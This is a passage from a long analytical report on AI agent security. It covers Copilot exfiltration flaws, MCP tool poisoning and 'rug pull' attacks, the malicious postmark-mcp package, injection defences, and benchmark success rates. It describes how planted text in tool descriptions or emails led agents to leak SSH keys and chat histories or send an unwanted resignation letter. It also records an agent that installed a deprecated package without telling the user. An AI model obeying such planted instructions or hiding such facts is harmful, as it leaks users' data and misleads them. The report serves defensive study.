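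The strictest rule is to block all outgoing traffic except to a few fixed destinations. The code interpreter was supposed to block all outgoing traffic, but the researchers got out because its isolation was faulty. That is a more familiar kind of bug than a wrong policy, and probably easier to fix for good. If the rule applied to the whole assistant, Copilot could no longer show pictures from the web, preview links or fetch a page that the employee had asked about. A less drastic version would block traffic only after Copilot had read an outsider's text, which requires software that tracks where data came from and where it may go.

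Customers could do little about these exits themselves. In the image routes the employee's computer contacted only Microsoft, and in the document route Microsoft's servers sent the data, so a company that watched its own network for connections to unknown sites would probably have seen nothing. Bargury, whose company works in this field, advises companies to assume that agents will find sensitive data, and to concentrate on detecting this and reacting quickly. Detection is of limited use here because the data is gone after a single request, but it could still cut short an attack that continues for days, provided that the customer can see what Copilot retrieved.

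### Microsoft's layers and Cato's verdict

Microsoft relies on several layers of defence. A classifier is meant to catch planted instructions, permissions limit what Copilot can retrieve, and link filtering, image restrictions and a sandbox are meant to stop data from leaking. When researchers report a vulnerability, Microsoft fixes it centrally for all customers. This approach requires only that an attacker find it hard to get through all the layers, so each layer can be imperfect.

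EchoLeak offers some support for it. The researchers had to defeat three separate controls and needed about three months to understand the product, which would deter a casual attacker. Microsoft closed every route described in both disclosures before the details became public, and neither disclosure identified a victim.

The Cato team nevertheless concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. The team acknowledged that the defences have evolved, but argued that the product has too: "As Copilot gains more ways to act, that familiar weakness gains more ways out." Cato sells security products for AI systems, so it benefits if customers doubt Microsoft's protections. The number of flaws found is also a poor measure of progress. The increase from one in 2025 to three in 2026 could mean that Copilot had become less safe, or that a team using AI agents for testing could search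 more thoroughly.

Cato's case is stronger on how instructions reach Copilot than on how data gets out. After more than a year of work on the defences, a stranger could still give Copilot instructions by email, and the classifier still missed them when they were worded like a normal request. Two disclosures can't show how often the classifier misses such instructions; that would take a controlled test. Nothing in ReLeak suggests that Microsoft's repair of the Teams route failed, but the same trick worked with another Microsoft service.

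Repairs were not much faster. Fixing EchoLeak took from January to May 2025. The team reported the ReLeak flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026, and the last fix came on 15 November, roughly three to three and a half months later. Until a flaw was fixed, an attacker who had also found it could have used it against any Copilot customer, and customers did not yet know to look for it.

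## Malicious, altered and abandoned tool servers

In the GitHub and Copilot attacks, a stranger sent harmful text to an agent whose tools were trustworthy. Tools can also be dangerous themselves, because an agent's owner may connect it to a server that an attacker wrote, one that became harmful after an update, or one that nobody maintains any more. The risk depends largely on where the server runs. A remote server runs on its publisher's machines and receives whatever the agent sends it. A local server runs on the user's own computer and, unless something confines it, can read the user's files and start other programs without involving the model.

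### The WhatsApp demonstration

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced the term "tool poisoning". The researchers connected Cursor, a programming agent, to a server of their own whose only tool added two numbers. The tool's description also contained an instruction to read the user's SSH key, a secret file that gives access to other computers, and to pass its contents in an extra input named `sidenote`. When the user asked for a sum, the agent read the key and sent it to the server with the numbers. Cursor asked for approval first, but the approval window did not show the key.

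That attack works only if the agent calls the hostile tool. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), published six days later, describes an attack that works without that call. Cursor now had two servers, a trusted one for reading and sending WhatsApp messages and the attacker's, which offered a random fact of the day. When the attacker's server first started, it supplied a harmless description, and the user approved the tool. From the second start onwards, it supplied a different description under the same tool name. According to the new description, every WhatsApp message had to go to a "proxy" phone number, together with a list of the user's recent chats to prove the user's identity.

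Because all connected servers' descriptions share one context, the model read this text as information about WhatsApp. When the user asked it to message a friend, it called the trusted server's `send_message` tool with the attacker's number as the recipient and the chat history in the body. The trusted server sent the message. The agent never called the fact tool, so a log of its calls would have shown only WhatsApp calls. WhatsApp's encryption did not prevent the attack because the message came from the user's own account.

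Invariant Labs call a change after approval a "rug pull". Some of the applications they looked at showed users a tool's description at the start but did not notify them when it changed. The user still had to confirm the WhatsApp message, but the window showed an unfamiliar number and what looked like the single word "Hi". The stolen text came after a long row of spaces, so the user had to scroll right to see it.

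The researchers also tried the attack without a hostile server, by sending the user a WhatsApp message with similar instructions. They had to adapt the wording and found this somewhat harder, but they still obtained the user's contacts. They suggest that models may give less weight to a tool's results than to its description. If this impression from a few trials is right, a tool description is a particularly good place for an attacker to put instructions.

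An attacker may not need explicit instructions. Beretta, Carlock and Pease warn in *MCP Tools* that a model may fill in an input called `summary_of_environment_details` with sensitive information just because of its name. A filter that searches descriptions for suspicious commands would not detect such an input.

### Differences between applications

The protocol does not require the receiving application to check tool descriptions. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of tool poisoning on seven applications. Six of them ran the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so differences among those six came mainly from the software around it. Five of the seven did not check descriptions for suspicious content before passing them to the model. Claude Desktop and Cline, a programming agent, showed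 the user every input of a tool call for approval, but the user had to scroll sideways to read long ones. Invariant Labs had exploited this weakness in 2025.

Huang and colleagues' experiment shows that the choice of application matters, but it held the model nearly constant, so it can't show whether the application matters more than the model, as they conclude. Models also differ in how vulnerable they are. The paper cites MCPTox, a benchmark that ran 1,312 malicious test cases against 20 models, using tools from 45 live servers. Attacks succeeded most often against OpenAI's o1-mini, at 72.8%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in fewer than 3% of cases. Newer models have replaced both, so these rates are weak evidence about current products.

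### postmark-mcp: theft in ordinary code

Postmark, a service that companies use to send email from their software, publishes the code of its MCP server on GitHub. In September 2025 a developer copied that code and published it as `postmark-mcp` on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. According to the security company Koi, fifteen versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16 then added one line that sent the developer a hidden copy of every email by putting his address in the BCC field. Koi calls this the first malicious MCP server found in real use. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, confirms the version number and the method.

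In the WhatsApp attack, a careful user could have found the stolen text by scrolling, but in this theft the agent's call contained only the recipient, subject and body that the user wanted. The server added the hidden copy afterwards. Because the theft involved no prompt injection, using a model that never followed planted instructions would not have prevented it.

The scale of the theft is uncertain. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that a fifth of these were in active use, and estimated that about 300 organisations were affected and 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen a day. This treats each active download as a separate organisation, and Koi did not measure any of the email traffic. Paubox gives 1,643 downloads in total before the package disappeared from npm, so the weekly figure covers nearly the package's whole life. Koi also warns that such a tool can be legitimate for months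 before it becomes malicious, but ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September, so users had at most two days of legitimate operation on which to base their trust.

When Koi contacted the developer, he deleted the package from npm without replying. That prevented new installations, but copies already on users' machines kept sending him their email.

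### OX Security's counts of suspicious servers

In its November 2026 report *Plug and Pray*, OX Security, which sells software-security products, tried to measure how common such servers are. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OX analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026 and tracked suspicious ones in four groups: npm packages, packages from the Python registry PyPI, MCP servers and agent skills, which are packaged instructions for particular tasks.

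OX found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 22% of the MCP servers it had flagged, and code that runs as soon as someone installs or loads the package in 16%. For agent skills, the corresponding figures were 26% and 0%. The magazine's account does not give the number of flagged servers or OX's criteria for flagging them, so readers cannot work out how likely a randomly chosen MCP server is to be poisoned. On these figures, a scanner that looks only for malicious code at installation would miss many of the servers OX flagged.

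Three other percentages concern who publishes a server and whether anyone can check it:

- OX could identify a source owner for 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of npm packages.
- 67% ran on infrastructure controlled by the publisher, where outsiders cannot verify which code is running.
- 82% were malicious in the first version OX observed.

The account gives no base for any of these percentages. The first two appear to be shares of all MCP servers, though they may cover only flagged ones. The 82% must be a share of the servers that OX judged malicious, since otherwise four in five of all servers would be malicious. Hosting a server on the publisher's own infrastructure is not suspicious in itself, because reputable companies such as GitHub do it, but it does mean that customers have to trust the publisher about the code.

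If the 82% figure is right, most malicious servers, unlike postmark-mcp, did not begin with clean versions. But some may have had a clean version before OX first looked at them.

Hasan and colleagues examined 1,899 open-source MCP servers and found patterns of tool poisoning in 5.5% and general security vulnerabilities in 7.2%, according to Huang and colleagues. A pattern of tool poisoning does not establish that the server's publisher meant harm.

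### Archived servers that agents still install

A developer can tell a programming agent to "set up a GitHub MCP" and leave the choice of package to the agent. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* reports on research into such sessions by Glow Labs, part of a security company. In one documented case, the agent chose an older example server by Anthropic over GitHub's official server. The example server came from an archived repository that will get no more security updates. Glow Labs saw the same pattern in several agents and in models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

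Glow Labs looked only at sessions in which an agent installed or suggested a deprecated server. In 98% of these sessions, the agent appears to have taken the package's name from the model's training data, and in the other 2% the user had asked for the old package by name. Because the study included no other sessions, it can't show how often agents choose a deprecated server.

Glow Labs found four serious flaws in the old servers. The worst is in the Puppeteer server, which lets an agent control a web browser. An injected instruction can make it start any program on the computer instead of the browser, even though the developer approved only web browsing. The maintainers replied that the repository had been archived since May 2025 and that there would be no fix. Glow Labs had not seen anyone exploit the flaw. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* describes how an injected instruction could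 make Anthropic's old Slack server leak data through Slack's link previews. Anthropic no longer maintains that server either.

The deprecated packages have had more than 17.3 million npm downloads since July 2025. One user or automated system can account for many downloads, so the number of people affected is unknown, but the packages are clearly still in wide use. Removing them is difficult because, according to Help Net Security, npm blocks an owner from withdrawing a package that has 300 or more weekly downloads, more than one owner, or other public packages that depend on it. The old GitHub server had six owners and 185,239 downloads in one week.

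A warning label may not be enough for an agent either. In one session the agent looked up the package, was told it was deprecated, and installed it anyway without mentioning the deprecation to the user. Nadav Claude Cohen of Glow thinks the applications running agents could refuse deprecated servers, but that every application would have to do so. He notes that security companies can already block such installations, an option his employer would profit from.

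### Changing code under a fixed version number

Software usually relies on other packages, called dependencies, which have dependencies of their own. Even if an organisation chooses a well-maintained server and fixes its version, the versions of these packages can still change. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* describes how James Lagermann of the network security company Corelight found this in its lab. An administrator's workstation ran one fixed release of a server for five weeks, and although nobody changed its configuration, the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including one for cryptography and one that handles access tokens.

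The cause was the launcher, `uvx`, which downloads and starts a Python package in one step. The server's project had a lock file listing the exact version and cryptographic fingerprint (hash) of every dependency, but `uvx` did not use it and relied on a looser list of requirements. Whenever `uvx` rebuilt the server's environment, it downloaded whatever versions met those requirements at the time.

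The article mentions no malicious code among the changed packages, so the study shows only an opportunity for attack. In June 2026, however, a variant of the Shai-Hulud worm hit MCP-themed packages on PyPI and targeted the keys of AI programming assistants. The servers on Corelight's workstation could reach 11 management systems, including the firewall, so a hijacked dependency would have run with access to those systems.

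Corelight then reviewed 35 servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation fetched dependencies from a public registry, either at every launch or whenever someone installed the server or built an image of it. Even administrators who followed the instructions carefully would have had the problem, though the 35 servers were not a random sample of MCP servers.

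### Flaws in honest servers

MCP servers and the programs around them also have ordinary bugs. CVE-2025-49596 was a flaw in MCP Inspector, a program that developers use to test servers. Island gives its severity as 9.4 out of 10 and explains that part of the program accepted requests without checking who sent them. According to Beretta and colleagues, an attacker could take control of a developer's computer if the developer visited a malicious web page while running MCP Inspector.

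Server-side request forgery is a more widespread mistake. A server takes a web address from the agent and fetches it without checking where it leads. Someone who can misdirect the agent can then make the server contact internal systems that outsiders cannot reach. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, October 2026) reports that the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin found it in servers from Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. All five fixed it. GitHub's advisory confirms Google's case (CVE-2026-14540, severity 8.0), but some of the other details come from Mohiuddin himself. JPMorgan's server had two tools for fetching documents, one that checked the address against a list of permitted domains and one that fetched any address it received.

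Mohiuddin predicted in May that teams with no shared code would keep making this mistake. His five cases do not establish how common it is, because he went looking for them. But Beretta and colleagues cite a March 2025 study in which 30% of the tested servers would fetch any address, which suggests that he is right.

In April 2026, OX Security and Anthropic disagreed over STDIO, in which an application starts a local server by running a command from its configuration and then exchanges text with it. OX Security's *150M+ Anthropic Downloads Exposed to Takeover* called this a systemic flaw, because an attacker who can change the command can run anything on the machine. 三木 (2026) sets out both positions in *「MCPにシステム的な脆弱性」とセキュリティ企業が指摘 Anthropicは仕様として修正を拒否*. OX wanted Anthropic's official development kits to accept only commands from an approved list, or only servers declared in a manifest, so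 that every product built on them would inherit the protection. Anthropic declined, replying that the existing behaviour was a safe default and that developers were responsible for cleaning the input.

Anthropic is right that this feature is meant to start programs. If only the computer's owner can edit the configuration, an attacker gains nothing from it. The danger arises in products that let outsiders' input reach the command, and OX found several. A restriction in the development kits would protect users when a developer forgets to check, which is a good argument for OX's proposal. The protection would be incomplete, because an approved list would probably have to include launchers such as `uvx`, which can download and run almost any package.

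OX's figures for the exposure are less convincing. Its page gives both "150M+" and "50M+" downloads. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* repeats OX's figure of 200,000 servers at risk, while 三木 gives more than 7,000. None of these numbers measures how many products let an outsider change the command.

### Registries, signatures, locks and sandboxes

Four safeguards come up repeatedly in these reports: a registry of approved servers, signed or pinned tool definitions, fully locked dependencies, and a sandbox around the server. Each addresses only some of the failures.

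| Failure | Approved registry | Signed or pinned definitions | Full dependency locking | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description poisoned from the start | Stops it if a reviewer notices | No help | No help | Confines the server, but not the agent's other tools |
| Description changed after approval | Stops it if a reviewer finds the hidden switch | A pin stops it, a signature alone does not | No help if the same code contains both descriptions | No help if a trusted tool sends the data |
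| Hidden copies in postmark-mcp | Stops it if only Postmark's own server is approved | A signature could expose the imitation | Keeps existing users on a clean version | Little help |
| Archived server with known flaws | Stops it if the registry drops old servers | No help | Preserves the flaws | Limits the damage |
| Changing dependencies | Helps if it requires locked installation | No help | Stops it | Limits the damage |
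| Bug in an honest server | Helps once someone has found the bug | No help | May delay the repair | Limits the damage |

A registry protects users only as well as it reviews the servers it lists. *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Li and Gao, 2025) lists six registries for MCP servers, including npm, where anyone can publish. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that OX found no marketplace vetting across 15,465 listed servers. Some entries pointed to expired domains, and anyone who registered one could answer the requests that agents still send there.

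Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolated containers, reviews the servers in its own catalogue. It ties each entry to an exact version of the source code, and two AI agents examine every proposed update before a person decides. This process would have had a good chance of catching postmark-mcp, where the update added a single suspicious line. Docker acknowledges that its reviewing agents can be misled by instructions hidden in the code they read, and its account gives no detection rate. A company also has to prevent its agents from installing anything outside the catalogue, because they may otherwise choose an archived server from memory.

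A signature shows who published a tool definition and that nobody else altered it, while a pin records the exact text that the user approved. The WhatsApp attacker owned the server and could have signed both the harmless description and the poisoned one, but a pin would have revealed the change. According to its developer, rather than an independent test, mcpseal stores a hash of each tool definition, compares it every time the server supplies the definition, and blocks a changed definition before it reaches the application. Pinning also works for remote servers, whose code the user cannot inspect. But it covers only the definition, so it could miss a change like the one in postmark-mcp, which was in the code and could leave the tool's description the same.

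There is some direct evidence that full locking works. Corelight froze five servers by installing each once from its lock file, starting it without the launcher and turning off update checks. Over two weeks and 457 starts, the installed packages never changed. However, locked code becomes outdated. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than those the launcher would have fetched that day, and some of those packages mattered for security. Somebody has to keep checking for vulnerabilities and renew the lock, as Lagermann does every night for the servers he maintains. Customers cannot lock remote servers, which could make up two-thirds of servers, based on OX's figures.

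The sources disagree about sandboxing. Invariant Labs write that isolating the hostile server would not have prevented the WhatsApp theft, whereas Docker's *MCP Horror Stories* blames unrestricted network access as well as tool poisoning. Invariant Labs are right about this attack, because the trusted server sent the data through WhatsApp, which it has to be able to reach. Cutting off the hostile server's network access after it had supplied its description would not have stopped the theft. The same restriction could have helped in the earlier demonstration with the adding tool, because the hostile server received the SSH key itself and could not have sent it on.

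Sandboxing is more useful against code that attacks the computer directly. OSV's *CVE-2026-46555* describes a WhatsApp server that, before version 0.2.1, accepted commands from any program running under the same user's account. A malicious local server could have sent messages through it without deceiving the model, and a sandbox that blocked connections to other local programs would have prevented this. A sandbox around the old Puppeteer server would also limit what an attacker's program could reach. Sandboxing would have done little against postmark-mcp, because an email server needs permission to send email and the hidden copies went out with the genuine messages.

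## Tests of training and filtering against injected instructions

Even if a company reviews its tool servers and locks their code, its agent can still receive a hostile email, because a trustworthy email tool delivers whatever arrives. Whether the attack succeeds then depends first on how the model treats the text. Developers have tried training the model to give some sources of instructions priority over others, and screening incoming text with a separate detector.

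### Training a model to rank instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), a paper from OpenAI, compares the language models of its time to a computer on which every program runs with full control. Operating systems solved that problem with levels of privilege, and the paper proposes similar levels for models, which should follow the more privileged source when two instructions conflict. For the ticket agent, the developer's standing instructions would rank first, then the employee's request, then anything in a ticket.

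A model has to learn this ranking from examples. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the OpenAI researchers wrote artificial conflicts between three levels of instruction and used them to train GPT-3.5, first by having it imitate good responses and then by rewarding its better responses. The paper also says that no published method goes beyond three or four levels or treats some violations as worse than others. It proposes five levels, with heavier training penalties for more serious violations.

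The model learns the ranking in training, and no separate mechanism enforces it. The ranking also helps only if the model detects a conflict. An instruction in a ticket to send the customer list to a stranger plainly conflicts with the employee's request, but an instruction to include related tickets "so the team has the background" may look like part of the job.

More recent training uses automated attackers. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, to build one that attacks the agent in its web browser, ChatGPT Atlas. ITPro quotes the company as saying that it keeps training the agent on the attacks that currently defeat it. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes an internal demonstration in which the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. The agent was supposed to draft an out-of-office reply, but it sent the user's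 chief executive a resignation letter. OpenAI then trained Atlas against attacks of this kind.

### Screening text with a detector

A detector is usually a second model that reads outside content and flags anything that looks like a planted instruction. Developers can update it without retraining the agent's own model. But it has the same trouble telling instructions from data, and Microsoft's classifier missed the Copilot attackers' instructions when they were worded like normal requests.

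Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a report published with the model on its abilities and safety tests, describes detectors at two points. In many of Anthropic's products, probes inspect the results of tool calls before the model acts on them. Some products also have a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous outgoing calls. Anthropic writes that an attack must defeat both layers independently. The layers inspect different things, but an attack disguised as routine work could have a better chance of getting past both.

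False alarms limit how strict a detector can be. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 items a day, one of them is hostile, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The detector will raise about 100 false alarms for each real attack, and reviewers will soon stop looking closely. Outside text also contains many instructions that an agent should follow, such as the installation steps in a README file. *StepGuard* (2026), a paper on a model that checks agents' actions, therefore also uses a benchmark called AgentDyn, which includes helpful instructions from third parties. A detector that blocks all of these will score well on security but make the agent much less useful.

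### AgentDojo's simulated workplaces

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti et al., 2024) measures both effects in a test environment with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. It simulates four settings: an office with email, a calendar and file storage; a bank; a travel booking service; and a workplace that uses the chat program Slack. The agent's tools read and change the simulated accounts, so a bank transfer changes the account's balance.

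Each security test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives an example where the user wants a summary of unread emails forwarded to a team leader, while the attacker wants calendar entries sent to an outside server. The attacker's text appears where an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as the body of an email.

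When the agent has finished, ordinary program code, rather than a language model, checks the accounts to see whether the email was sent or the money transferred. AgentDojo also gives the agent the attacker's goal as if a user had requested it, to check that the agent can carry it out. Otherwise, an agent unable to make a bank transfer would appear to have resisted an attack that asked for one.

Usefulness is the share of user tasks the agent completes correctly. AgentDojo measures it both with and without an attack. Attack success is the share of tests in which the attacker achieves their goal. Combining the two into a single score could hide a bad trade between them. For example, an agent that refuses every tool call has an attack success rate of zero but completes none of the tasks that need tools.

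Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledged that they used fairly simple attacks and defences. Researchers still use the environment. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), for example, ran 13 models from six providers through all four settings. But public tests with fixed attacks have become less informative about the newest models. Anthropic reports that Claude models have reached the top of the scale on most of them, and OpenAI has dropped two of its own older injection tests for the same reason.

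### Defences against attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is, because real attackers change their approach when it fails. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) measured this effect by attacking twelve published defences with methods adjusted to each one. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the defences were meant to stop injection, and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get a model to break its rules. The defences included specially trained models, detectors and protective wording in the prompt.

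The researchers tested the defences with adaptive attacks, using both automated search and human attackers. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but most failed more than 90% of the time against the adaptive attacks. In a contest with a prize fund and over 500 participants, the human attackers beat every defence they faced.

Unlike a stranger filing a support ticket, these attackers could try many times and see the results, and some of their automated methods needed access to a model's internal calculations. The defences were mostly research prototypes tested one at a time, so the 90% figure is not an estimate for a commercial product with several layers of defence. The drop from near-total protection to near-total failure is still strong evidence that a low attack success rate on old attacks is a poor predictor of the rate on new ones. Anthropic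 cites the paper for this reason and now also tests its models against adaptive attackers.

### Success rates in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI report results from Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect injections. Gray Swan is a company that tests how well AI systems resist attack. Anthropic says Gray Swan built the benchmark with model developers and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Participants in a competition looked for attacks that would make an agent leak or destroy data, compromise a system or move money. Anthropic's version has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on several models.

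The table shows these results alongside others from 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives defence rates for the company's internal test, and these are converted to attack rates here.

| Setting | Model and protection | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks, reported by Anthropic | Claude Opus 5, no added safeguards | 1 / 15 | 0.2% / 2.0% |
| Same | GPT-5.6 Sol, public service | 1 / 15 | 3.1% / 20.0% |
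| Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks, reported by OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 27.0% |
| Same | GPT-6 Astra, safeguards on | 15 | 8.5% |
| OpenAI's automated attacker, indirect attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol | Average per attempt | 3.77% |
| Same | GPT-6 Astra | Average per attempt | 0.21% |
| Anthropic's browser test, 129 scenarios | Claude Opus 4.8, without / with safeguards | 1 | 31.5% / 0.5% |
| Same number of scenarios | Claude Opus 5, with safeguards | Not stated | 0% |
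| Anthropic's test of agents that operate a screen | Claude Opus 4.6, no safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% |
| LivePI | Claude Opus 4.6 | Not stated | 10.7% |
| LivePI | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not stated | 29.6% |

The Opus 4.8 browser figures come from VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, and the screen figures also come from VentureBeat. The Opus 5 browser figure comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists the LivePI scores from May 2026 on its page *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*. The LivePI scores are the only figures in the table that do not come from a model's developer, and they cover older models.

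The table's scores of 2.0% for Opus 5 and 8.5% for Astra come from different versions of the Gray Swan test, so they do not show that Opus 5 is four times as resistant. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% in Anthropic's version and 27.0% in OpenAI's, which used a larger set of attacks, some of them newer. Astra was also tested with its safeguards on, while Opus 5 had none added. Comparisons within one version are more reliable, though still imperfect. Anthropic tested its rivals' models through their public services, which may have had extra protection, and it excludes Gemini 3.1 Pro from direct comparison because participants had developed attacks against that model.

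Even the ranking of the models can depend on the test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average success rates for OpenAI's automated attacker of 3.77% against Sol and 2.94% against Luna, another GPT-5.6 model, which makes Luna slightly more resistant. On Anthropic's version of the Gray Swan test, Luna was much less resistant than Sol, and attackers succeeded against Luna within 15 attempts 43.9% of the time.

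From Sol to Astra, attackers' success rate also fell much more in OpenAI's internal test, by a factor of about 18, than in Gray Swan's, where it fell by a factor of about three. A likely reason is that OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, the same automated attacker it uses to test them, so they may improve more against GPT-Red's style of attack than against other people's. Gray Swan's smaller improvement is probably the better guide to what Astra's users can expect.

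Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, appears to continue the trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card. But the card also warns that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

The evidence for detectors varies by setting. In the browser, safeguards cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5% per attempt. For the older Opus 4.6 operating a screen, they cut the success rate within 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts without any safeguards. A company assessing its own risk therefore needs a result for the kind of agent it runs, with the safeguards it will use.

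### From one hostile item to a thousand

Even a very low rate becomes a concern when an agent reads a lot of hostile text. Suppose each hostile item has a 0.1% chance of redirecting the agent. By the same calculation as for the hundred tickets in the first section, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent items succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

A support desk that received one hostile ticket a day would receive 1,000 in less than three years. To keep the chance that at least one of them succeeds to about 1%, the success rate per ticket would have to fall to about one in 100,000. A test with a few thousand attacks could not confirm a rate that low.

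Published results show that repeated attempts are not independent, meaning that the outcome of one attempt gives some information about the next. The next table compares the measured rates with the rates independence would predict. The Opus 4.5 figures are from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model | Success in one attempt | Number of attempts | Prediction if independent | Measured |
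|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

The measured rates are lower because the one-attempt figure is an average over easy and hard cases. An attacker whose first ten attempts fail is probably facing a hard case, so the next attempt is less likely than average to work.

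The formula can also underestimate the risk. If a model always follows one of 1,000 wordings and never follows the others, the average success rate is 0.1%, but an attacker who tries all 1,000 is certain to succeed. The wording that works will then work every time, including on other companies' agents that use the same model. Anthropic points out that a single planted text on a public page can compromise any agent that processes it. Companies could therefore see no break-ins for months and then many at once.

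### Falling rates and the claim that injection will persist

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and OpenAI both expressed doubt that prompt injection would ever go away. David C of the NCSC was doubtful because models have no separate channel for data. OpenAI published *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) two weeks later. According to eWeek, the company compared prompt injection to online scams and said that it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

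The best evidence against this pessimism is that attack success rates have fallen quickly. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, to 2.0% for Opus 5 in July. The browser result is more impressive, because Anthropic's browser tests use adaptive attackers and none succeeded against Opus 5 with its safeguards. The Decoder suggested that Anthropic may have solved the problem for browsers.

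The result does not support a claim that strong. If 2.3% of all similar scenarios were vulnerable, a test of 129 randomly chosen ones would still find none about 5% of the time. Anthropic also supplied the model, the safeguards and the test. People outside the company will have more time and other ideas, and given what happened to the twelve defences, it is reasonable to wait for their results before relying on a score of zero.

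David C and OpenAI deny that anyone can rule out injection altogether, which is compatible with a fall in the success rate of attacks. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) similarly says that general prevention is impossible, although models are getting better at blocking particular attacks. For the models companies can use now, the evidence supports claims of a large reduction in risk, but not a guarantee that every injection will fail.

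The value of that reduction depends on how much harm a single successful attack could do. OpenAI compares these attacks with scams. Banks can tolerate some fraud because they can cap payments and sometimes recover the money. Some successful attacks may also be tolerable when an agent drafts replies for a person to check. But a company cannot take back a confidential file once an agent has sent it to a stranger, so even a 0.1% success rate may be too high for an agent with that kind of access, unless there are also limits that do not depend on the model's judgement.

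## The authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol

Access tokens can limit an agent without relying on the model's judgement, because a server can refuse a call even if the model has been tricked into requesting it. The Model Context Protocol had no rules for access tokens when Anthropic released it in November 2024. AWS's *Open Protocols for Agent Interoperability Part 2* explains that users at first downloaded servers and ran them on their own machines. Strangers may be able to reach a remote server, so it needs a way to identify who is making a request. The protocol's maintainers added one later, while developers were already building on the protocol.

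### Four revisions in sixteen months

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) changelog for 26 March 2025 lists the protocol's first authorisation framework, which was optional and based on OAuth 2.1, a draft update of OAuth. In the main example, the MCP server also issued the tokens, so the developer of a small calendar tool would have had to run a login system too. That version of the protocol required servers to validate tokens but did not explicitly require them to check that a token was meant for them. Clients did not have to name the server they wanted a token for.

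The revision of 18 June 2025 moved user sign-in and token issuing to a dedicated authorisation server, so the MCP server now only checks tokens (Parecki, 2025). It also required clients to name the target server when requesting a token, to prevent malicious servers from obtaining access tokens (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

Authorisation servers also needed a way to recognise thousands of client applications they had never dealt with. The maintainers wrote on the Model Context Protocol blog that nobody could register every client with every authorisation server. The revision of 25 November 2025 therefore recommended that a client identify itself with a web address (explained below). According to Model Context Protocol (2025), the revision also let a server ask for further permissions as an agent needed them.

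The main change in the 28 July 2026 revision was to remove sessions and the opening handshake between client and server. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the authorisation changes as minor. These include a new check on which authorisation server has replied to a client, and a rule that a client must not reuse one authorisation server's credentials with another.

By then the protocol's development kits were being downloaded more than 400 million times a month, four times as many as at the start of the year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). New rules protect users only once developers adopt them, and adoption is slow. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (2026) noted in January that more products implemented the June 2025 revision than the November one.

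### Connecting to a remote server

Suppose an employee wants her agent to use her company's calendar server, which follows the July revision. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the sequence:

1. **Discovery.** The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it with the status code 401 and points the client to a document that names at least one authorisation server. The client then fetches that authorisation server's own description.
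2. **Client identification.** The client tells the authorisation server which application is asking.
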